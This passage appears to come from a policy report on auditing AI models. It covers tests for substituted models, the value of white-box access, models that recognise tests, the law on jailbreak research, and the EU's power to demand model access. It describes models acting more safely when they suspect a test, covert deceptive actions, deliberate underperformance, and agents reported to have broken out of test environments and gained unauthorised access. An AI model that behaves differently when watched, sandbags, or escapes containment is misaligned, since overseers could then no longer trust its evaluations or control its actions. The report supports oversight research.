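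Later work has found that the test can miss a provider that cheats only some of the time and can wrongly flag honest providers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model with answers from the original, and the test did no better than chance when 20% came from the compressed model. Honest providers can be flagged because many add a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message, which changes the wording of the answers even though the weights are the same. *AgentProv* (2026) treats this as a structural failure of tests based on text, and proposes comparing which tools a model chooses to use instead. In that work, according to Parikh (2026) in *Forty Questions*, an added prompt led Gao's test to reject honest models 67% of the time. A successor, the rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs only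 one answer per prompt from the service but rejected honest models 53% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to fix both problems. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different randomness setting, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. In 13 of 16 settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of using 200 requests to catch a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time. For each of 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When the method's developers recalibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same honest variation, neither ever caught 10% substitution by the main substitute models.

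An important exception is a previous release of Alibaba's Qwen, served from the developer's own platform. *API-TAIL* never detected it at 10% substitution under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. A developer deceiving a regulator would probably use a similarly close relative of its public model. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

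Parikh's method identifies a model without access to its weights. It compares the model's one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet" with the answers that 94 known models tend to give. With forty answers, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time, though a system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. An audit of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, cost $7.20 and found that 92 of 96 services matched the model they advertised. One of the other four sold Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Another gave answers consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unresolved.

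Bills can also show that a provider has added hidden text to a prompt. Parikh was charged for 1,247 input tokens when he asked xAI's Grok 4.7 for the date, compared with 12 when he asked GPT-4o, so somebody had put a long hidden text before his question. A tester could likewise compare the bills of an identified account and an ordinary one. Matching bills would not rule out a difference in hidden text, because five models gave the correct date without any charge for text that contained it.

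Most of this research is about hosting companies that substitute cheaper versions of open-weight models, where the tester can obtain a reference copy. If a developer keeps its weights private, the tester has to use the answers given to ordinary accounts as the reference. The tester can then show that two groups of customers receive different answers, but not which version the developer evaluated internally. Cai and colleagues see more promise in processors that can certify which code and weights they are running. In their trial, these processors slowed a busy server by less than 3%, but the developer would have to agree to use them.

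### What extra access buys

Casper and colleagues argue that even an auditor who is certain of reaching the right model learns too little from questions and answers. Black-box auditors have to guess which prompts matter and cannot test filters separately from the model behind them. A developer that knows the tests can also fool them by correcting only those answers. White-box access helps with some of these problems. For example, auditors can use gradients to search for changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such a search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, to recover suppressed abilities, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results.

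Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum and put more weight on its advantages. It works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks and, in their account, guarantees results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. That last claim is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor reaches the same model as other users and the model responds to the auditor's questions as it would to theirs.

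Both papers argue mainly from principle and from other people's experiments. Cen and two colleagues later ran experiments to measure how much access helps an auditor. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026), they varied the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing capacity, and recorded how well the audit went for each combination. The auditor was a "probe", a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They measured its computing capacity by its number of parameters.

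| Audit task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Decision; raw score; three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether the developer returned the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Decision; raw score; three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
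| Detect whether a reply is a lie | Four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba | Reply text; word probabilities; internal states at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,186 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe was reasonably large. Full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor who saw only the decisions did about as well as one with full access. More data and compute could therefore replace access. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

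In the manipulation task, neither more queries nor more parameters helped probes that were given only the model's yes-or-no decisions. The imaginary developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the decisions stayed at about 0.5. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to the hidden layers.

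A chatbot's reply contains far more information than a yes or a no, so black-box auditors of language models are probably less limited than this result suggests. The substitution tests support this, since they catch many swaps from text alone. The experiment also tested a swapped input, not a swapped model.

In the lie-detection task, access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, added 0.13 on average on the same scale, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for missing access. Probes with no hidden layers but 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. Probes with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The trade-off between transcripts and access also depended on the model. On Mistral's model, more transcripts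 could fully replace the missing layers, and deeper layers continued to improve the score.

These probes were trained on models instructed to lie, and they did much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models chose a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful request, probes for the Llama and Mistral models performed close to chance. Extra training data often lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, and so did access to hidden layers for lies told under this pressure. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes were memorising details of the lies in their training data.

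The manipulation result supports Casper and colleagues, because no number of queries made up for seeing only decisions in that task. The lie-detection result supports them on the value of looking inside a model. It also qualifies the idea that more access is always better, because one layer gave nearly all the benefit and the advantage did not reliably carry over to new lies. The fairness result contradicts them on questions about averages. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool favours men might do better to negotiate for more queries than for the weights.

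But Goyal and colleagues did not test the strongest parts of the 2024 argument. They read internal states with probes, but they did not search for jailbreaks with gradients or fine-tune a model to recover a hidden skill, and those are the methods that address worst cases. An average stabilizes after a few hundred queries, while a harmful answer that one unusual prompt produces may never appear. They also used "compute" to mean the size of a small detector, so their results don't show how far a large elicitation budget could replace access.

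The models tested also limit the conclusions. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used open-weight language models of up to 72 billion parameters on benchmark data. Nobody has yet drawn these curves for a closed frontier model, and doing so would require its developer's help. Each point on the published charts is the best of 64 runs, chosen using the test data, so every combination looks somewhat better than an auditor with one attempt should expect.

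### When the model recognises the test

Using an ordinary account hides the tester from the developer, but the model may still recognize from the prompt that it is being tested. For example, the company in the scenario may have a made-up name, or incriminating emails may be unrealistically easy to find. A model with this evaluation awareness may behave better than it would for a real customer. This can happen without any dishonesty by the developer, who may be misled as much as the tester.

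Developers regularly report that their models speculate about being in a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI, cites such reports in the system cards (the documents that developers publish about a new model) for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to test whether this speculation affects behaviour. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions, a measure of deceptive behaviour, from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks into other reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

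Reading a model's reasoning shows that it suspects a test only if it mentions the suspicion. In 2026, Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns internal activations into text to look for unmentioned suspicion in Mythos Preview. It found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. A newer method for translating activations found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had never mentioned it. The figures differ partly because they come from different methods, and none is a settled estimate of how often models recognise tests.

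Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, and it wants more access to them. It also reports Anthropic's figures second-hand. Its recommendation that evaluators assume every black-box result is affected goes further than these numbers support. The o3 experiment is still good evidence that awareness can change behaviour a lot, because the experimenters changed the remarks and measured the resulting behaviour.

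If a model can recognise tests, its good results are less reliable than its bad ones. Cheating during a test still shows that the model will cheat. But good behaviour may only mean that it recognised the test, so even 30,000 clean answers put no limit on what it might do when it believes a request is real. Capability tests are also less reliable if a model underperforms on purpose, though a success still proves that it has the capability.

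Covert accounts don't prevent a model from recognising a test, since it can do so from the content even if its developer doesn't know who sent it. Testers can make their prompts more realistic, ideally by adapting records of real work, and can compare the model's behaviour in obviously artificial and more natural versions of the same situation. A difference in behaviour is informative, but the absence of one is inconclusive because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

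With white-box access, testers can train probes to detect signs of test awareness that don't appear in a model's text. They can also weaken the internal signals linked to that awareness and rerun the test. When Anthropic weakened these signals in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants developers to offer outside evaluators the same controls, which testers of open-weight models already have.

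Weakening one internal signal may disturb others, so some of the extra misbehaviour could be a side effect of the intervention. Probes for evaluation awareness could fail as the lie detectors did, working well on the kinds of test used to train them but poorly on new ones. An auditor would need to check a probe on unfamiliar tests before treating a negative result as evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

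## The legal right to test without permission

Testing a commercial model well often means breaking its developer's rules. Testers try jailbreaks, send thousands of automated prompts and may use accounts that hide who they are, and most terms of service restrict at least some of this. The developer can respond by closing the tester's account, suing for breach of contract, or bringing a claim under computer-misuse law or under copyright law for getting around a technical protection. Prosecutors can also use some of these laws, but researchers most often complain about losing their accounts.

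### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users prohibited extracting output automatically, getting around rate limits or safety measures, and using output to build competing models. Jailbreak research breaks the second rule, and a large automated test may break the first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found similar restrictions at most large developers. Anthropic's policy at the time disallowed "adversarial testing". Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

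Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. They withheld most of the details to protect those researchers, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or why. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. In one public case, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he showed that its image generator would reproduce copyrighted images. When he opened two more accounts to finish the work, Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

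A banned researcher can lose more than the fees, because other projects may depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose safer subjects for this reason, or share their findings only with people they know. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had already deterred.

Downloading a model's weights removes the risk that the developer will close the tester's account, but some contractual risks remain. Under Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, users lost their rights to the model if they used its output in intellectual property litigation.

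A developer that sued a tester for breach of contract would normally have to prove a loss to recover more than a token sum, but defending the case could still cost a university researcher far more than the research did.

### American computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue over the same conduct. Two court decisions make it unlikely that breaking the terms of service counts as unauthorised access, which could otherwise make an ordinary jailbreak a federal crime.

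To test job sites' algorithms for discrimination, the researchers in Sandvig v. Barr (2020) wanted to create fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaching a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. The ruling is probably the closest precedent for testing a model through covert accounts, but other courts are free to disagree.

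In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had used his own login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade using it for that purpose. A person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases. A tester with a valid account who asks forbidden questions therefore has a good argument that they did not enter a closed part of the computer. But the Court left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier can.

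A tester's legal position is weaker after a ban. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who gets such a letter and then opens a new account could face the same claim.

Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been that "good-faith security research should not be charged". As CyberScoop describes it, the policy concerns criminal charges, so a developer can still sue. It defines good-faith research as the testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. Tricking a chatbot into revealing another customer's data easily fits that definition, but it is less clear that testing whether the chatbot gives women worse medical advice does.

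### The Copyright Office's refusal in 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. An AI service runs on copyrighted software, so researchers worried that its logins and filters might count as such measures. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers supported an exemption for good-faith research on whether AI is trustworthy, including research unrelated to security.

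The U.S. Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024, mostly for reasons that help testers. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, reviewed the techniques researchers use and found that section 1201 probably does not prohibit them.

| Technique | The Register's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention | The new login is valid |
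| Coping with rate limits | Section 1201 does not inhibit the research | Testers can slow down and retry, among other methods |
| Jailbreak prompts | Unlikely to be circumvention | The system seems to process them like any other prompt |
| Fine-tuning a model to weaken its safety training | A claim would face several obstacles | Safety training is unlikely to count as an effective access control, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it |

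The Register also found no example of anyone abandoning research because of section 1201. She worried that an exemption might imply that testing outside its limits was illegal. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Testers still face some legal risk, because a developer could argue in court that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt is circumvention. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, thought so and supported an exemption, though it agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits. The Register's view is persuasive in court but not binding. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*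 fairly describes the outcome as a partial win.

An exemption would have done little for researchers whose accounts were closed. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the Register of Copyrights attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it.

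In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office proposed on 28 October 2026 to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine in more detail. The exemption for security research should therefore last until October 2030. The Office sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and set a 7 December deadline for supporters' evidence, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

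### Britain and the European Union

British law gives testers less protection. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access is unauthorised if they lack consent from whoever is entitled to control that access. A developer could argue that it consents only to access by users who follow its terms, and the Act has no general defence for research.

The government has promised to change this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities and follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). The King's Speech in May 2026 placed the reform in a National Security Bill, which the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called a turning point. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record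 that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence that researchers had hoped for. A reform clause was still pending in September, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Even a broad version might not help AI testers much, since a defence for reporting vulnerabilities does not obviously cover someone who reports that a model lies or helps with weapons.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems is more favourable to testers. Member states must criminalise intentional access without right when the intruder infringes a security measure. A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. Whether a jailbreak infringes a security measure is a separate question, and national laws differ. In 2026, Latvia went further by consulting on a safe harbour for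 security researchers in its national cybersecurity law (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue such testers or close their accounts, because protection from lawsuits is little use to a tester who has lost access.

Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under the CFAA, give up claims under section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it restricts one, and restore accounts it closed by mistake. The protection would cover anyone who followed the conditions, whether or not they worked for a university. Researchers could test for any behaviour the usage policy prohibits,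 including hate speech and dangerous advice.

In return, testers would have to stay within the systems the developer lists, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A researcher with embarrassing findings would be relying on the goodwill of the company they had embarrassed, so Longpre and colleagues want developers to give up the final decision. Their proposed safe harbour would not protect anyone from prosecution, however, and making a model generate certain illegal images can be a crime whatever the purpose.

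*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and a larger group of researchers, proposes three changes to how flaws are handled after a tester finds them. The first is standard flaw reports, so that developers can reproduce the problem. The second is disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect the testers who use them. The third is shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. This infrastructure would matter most for attacks that work on several companies' models, because a tester who finds one today may have to contact each developer separately.

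Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Developers can use it instead of drafting their own, but it protects researchers only if a developer adopts it.

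Legislators have done less. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. The closest official equivalent is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to monitor a released model, if the evaluators meet conditions much like those above. The Code is voluntary, and the promise does not cover someone who simply opens an account.

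### The case for restrictions

Developers have good reasons for some of their rules. Anyone who wants help with a pathogen can claim to be a researcher, and the model may answer before the developer discovers the lie. Copying a model also looks a lot like testing it, since both involve sending many varied prompts and saving the answers. The American accusation that Moonshot copied Anthropic's models shows that this worry has a basis. A successful attack may also expose personal information from the training data or from other users.

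The usual reply is that a safe harbour protects only those who can show afterwards that they kept to its conditions. It can exclude anyone who sells the model's answers or trains a rival model on them, and HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* already excludes research done for extortion. This reply is convincing for the promise not to sue. Malicious users abroad were never much afraid of an American lawsuit, so a developer loses little by making that promise to honest researchers.

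The technical promise is harder to defend, because closing accounts is one of the few things a developer can do to stop such a user. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for research on its social media data.

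But a key that identifies researchers also makes it easier for the developer to substitute a different model, because the developer can see which requests come from them. Appeals after a suspension avoid this problem, since testers can stay anonymous until the developer closes an account. However, the suspension interrupts the test, and this approach probably allows some misuse that advance vetting would have prevented. A regulator worried about deception should want both routes.

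### Permission is not access

A safe harbour permits people to test systems they can already access, but it does not require developers to supply anything. Longpre and colleagues limited their proposal to publicly released systems, and even with those, a protected tester has only a customer's access.

An American law protecting researchers from lawsuits would also have no effect abroad. When researchers tried to jailbreak Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, Baidu suspended their accounts after repeated failed attempts, so they could run only a small experiment. The law would not have made Baidu reopen the accounts.

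For the most dangerous models, lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than legal risk, at home as well as abroad. According to *Policy Pulse*, Google restricted Gemini Cyber to vetted defenders and Anthropic paused external safety testing in early September 2026. A promise not to sue would not have given unvetted outsiders access to Gemini Cyber or restarted Anthropic's tests. If a company never releases a model, outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees to give them access or a law compels it to.

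## The European Union's power to demand access to a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order developers to give it access to a model for testing, and to fine those that refuse. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission delegates this work to its AI Office. National regulators can only ask the Commission to use these powers.

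The rules apply to "providers", companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, whether free or paid. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act sets out the procedure in four articles: *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines.

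### From the first letter to a fine

The Commission will usually start by asking for documents. It can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act does not fix the length of the deadline. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

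The AI Office can then evaluate the model, either to check compliance when the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The Commission could go straight to testing a model it thought dangerous, because an investigation of systemic risk does not have to follow a failed request for information. One likely trigger is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its approval.

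Before demanding access, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls its informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A developer that wants to delay formal action has good reason to agree to talks.

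If talks fail, the Commission issues a decision demanding access. The decision must give reasons, set a time limit and state the fine for refusal.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer that blocks the evaluation also blocks this kind of request. Article 93 does not set the same condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, although these steps are harsher. They only have to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still want strong evidence before it accepted a recall. Article 94 also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, including a hearing before authorities impose a measure, except in urgent cases. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding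 and close the case.

The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to a model. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains no separate cap. The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the developer preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

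The Act leaves it unclear whether the Commission can also charge a penalty for each day that a refusal continues. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for calculating the amount, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines. Without daily penalties, a developer that has paid its fine has less reason to give access to the model. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine the developer again if it refused.

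### What the Commission can ask to see

The Act mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July to set out the detailed procedure, is more specific. Access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

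On paper, this goes beyond AL3, the deepest access level that Charnock and colleagues proposed. But the access has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights just to check a company's copyright policy.

The regulation also deals with developers that cooperate as little as possible. An access decision can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, and the developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A developer that offered an API but limited testers to a few hundred questions a day would probably break this rule.

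The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would keep the Commission's questions private, much as running downloaded weights does. But the developer has to turn the logging off, and the Commission would need access to the hosting infrastructure to confirm that it had.

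Turning off logging doesn't prevent the developer from substituting a different model either, because the developer still knows which account belongs to the Commission. Testers with both the weights and access to the infrastructure could compare their copy with the files the developer uses to serve paying customers. The developer could still show them a decoy server, but more of its staff would have to take part in the deception.

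The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources they share with a developer, and whether the Commission has appointed them before. It must also consider any contracts they have had with the developer under evaluation or other developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on recent contracts would have excluded much of the available expertise, since private evaluators such as Apollo Research gained their experience of frontier models largely by working with developers.

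Experts must declare their interests and keep the information they obtain secure. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### A refusal, step by step

Suppose a developer based outside the EU sells a chatbot in the EU and has an annual turnover of €20 billion. It doesn't want the Commission to test the underlying model, and it delays the case at every opportunity. The times in the table assume a fairly quick investigation, since the law doesn't specify most of them.

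| Step | Assumed time | Deadline in law | How the developer can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 4 weeks, plus a 2-week extension | The Commission sets it | Ask for more time or answer only in part |
| Commission reads the reply and consults the Board | 7 weeks | None | Send thousands of pages |
| Structured dialogue (optional) | 6 weeks | None | Propose more meetings and vague commitments |
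| Access decision | 3 weeks | The Commission sets it | Ask for more time or open only a restricted API |
| Commission prepares preliminary findings | 8 weeks | None | Offer partial access, which the Commission then has to assess |
| Developer replies to the findings | 3 weeks | At least 21 days | Ask for more time or dispute access to confidential files |
| Commission decides on the fine | 13 weeks | Five years, restarting with each investigative step | Offer better access at the last moment |

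The case takes 46 weeks and ends with a fine of at most €600 million, but the Commission still has not seen the model. The only period fixed in days is the 21-day minimum, which protects the developer.

The European Commission's implementing regulation limits some delaying tactics. A developer must request an extension before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission can refuse if the delay would harm the investigation. The written reply to the preliminary findings cannot exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Commission can ignore anything submitted late. It also has plenty of time to impose a fine, because the five-year limit starts only when a continuing refusal ends. Restarts can extend that limit to ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it.

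The developer could also ask the EU's courts to annul the access decision. This would not suspend the decision automatically, but the developer might prefer to wait for a judgment before handing anything over. It could then challenge the fine as well.

Even 46 weeks may be optimistic. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the developer in the example could have replaced its model several times before the Commission fined it for withholding the original.

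The Commission could save at least 12 weeks by investigating a systemic risk directly, skipping the request for information and the dialogue. It can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. These measures require a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A refusal of access might count as the breach, but the Commission would still need evidence of the danger, which the blocked evaluation was supposed to provide. It might get that evidence from tests of the public version or from a leaked document.

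Because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, the developer could also claim that the Commission had used an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the Act does not contain.

### The record since August 2026

Before its powers began in August, the Commission depended on developers to offer access. According to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026), OpenAI volunteered access to a new model in May, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access to its models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quoted a spokesperson saying that once the powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed".

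The Commission first used those powers three weeks after they took effect, but only to request information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

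Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later described two sets of requests. One went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and concerned safety, and the other went to about 20 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests alone went to more than 30 companies, and that the safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

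The August letters are titled "Simple request for information", and a developer that ignored one could point to the title and claim that it had no duty to reply. According to Mondaq, the Act distinguishes, for some AI systems, between simple requests, which companies may ignore, and requests made by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models and requires providers to supply the information.

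On 11 September, after agents from OpenAI had broken out of test environments, a Commission spokesperson threatened further measures, saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the press learned that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the legal form of the requests was not public.

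KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received two requests for information and that the Commission got their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

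By then the Commission had not announced any evaluation, access decision or fine under these powers. Article 92 does not require it to announce evaluations, so it could have begun one of another company. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the Commission can get answers from companies that have a European business to protect and had already admitted the incidents. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer refused access to its weights. Replies from the Chinese recipients would better test the power's reach, but the Commission's December statement covered only the two American companies.

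### Models and companies beyond its reach

The Commission's power to demand access to a model depends on the model being on the EU market. The definitions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A company that never offers a model in the EU does not count as its provider, so the Commission has no clear right to demand access, however dangerous the model may be.

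The same problem arises with internal deployment. A developer could sell one model in Europe and keep a stronger one for its own research. A recital in the Act's preamble suggests that the obligations do not cover a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

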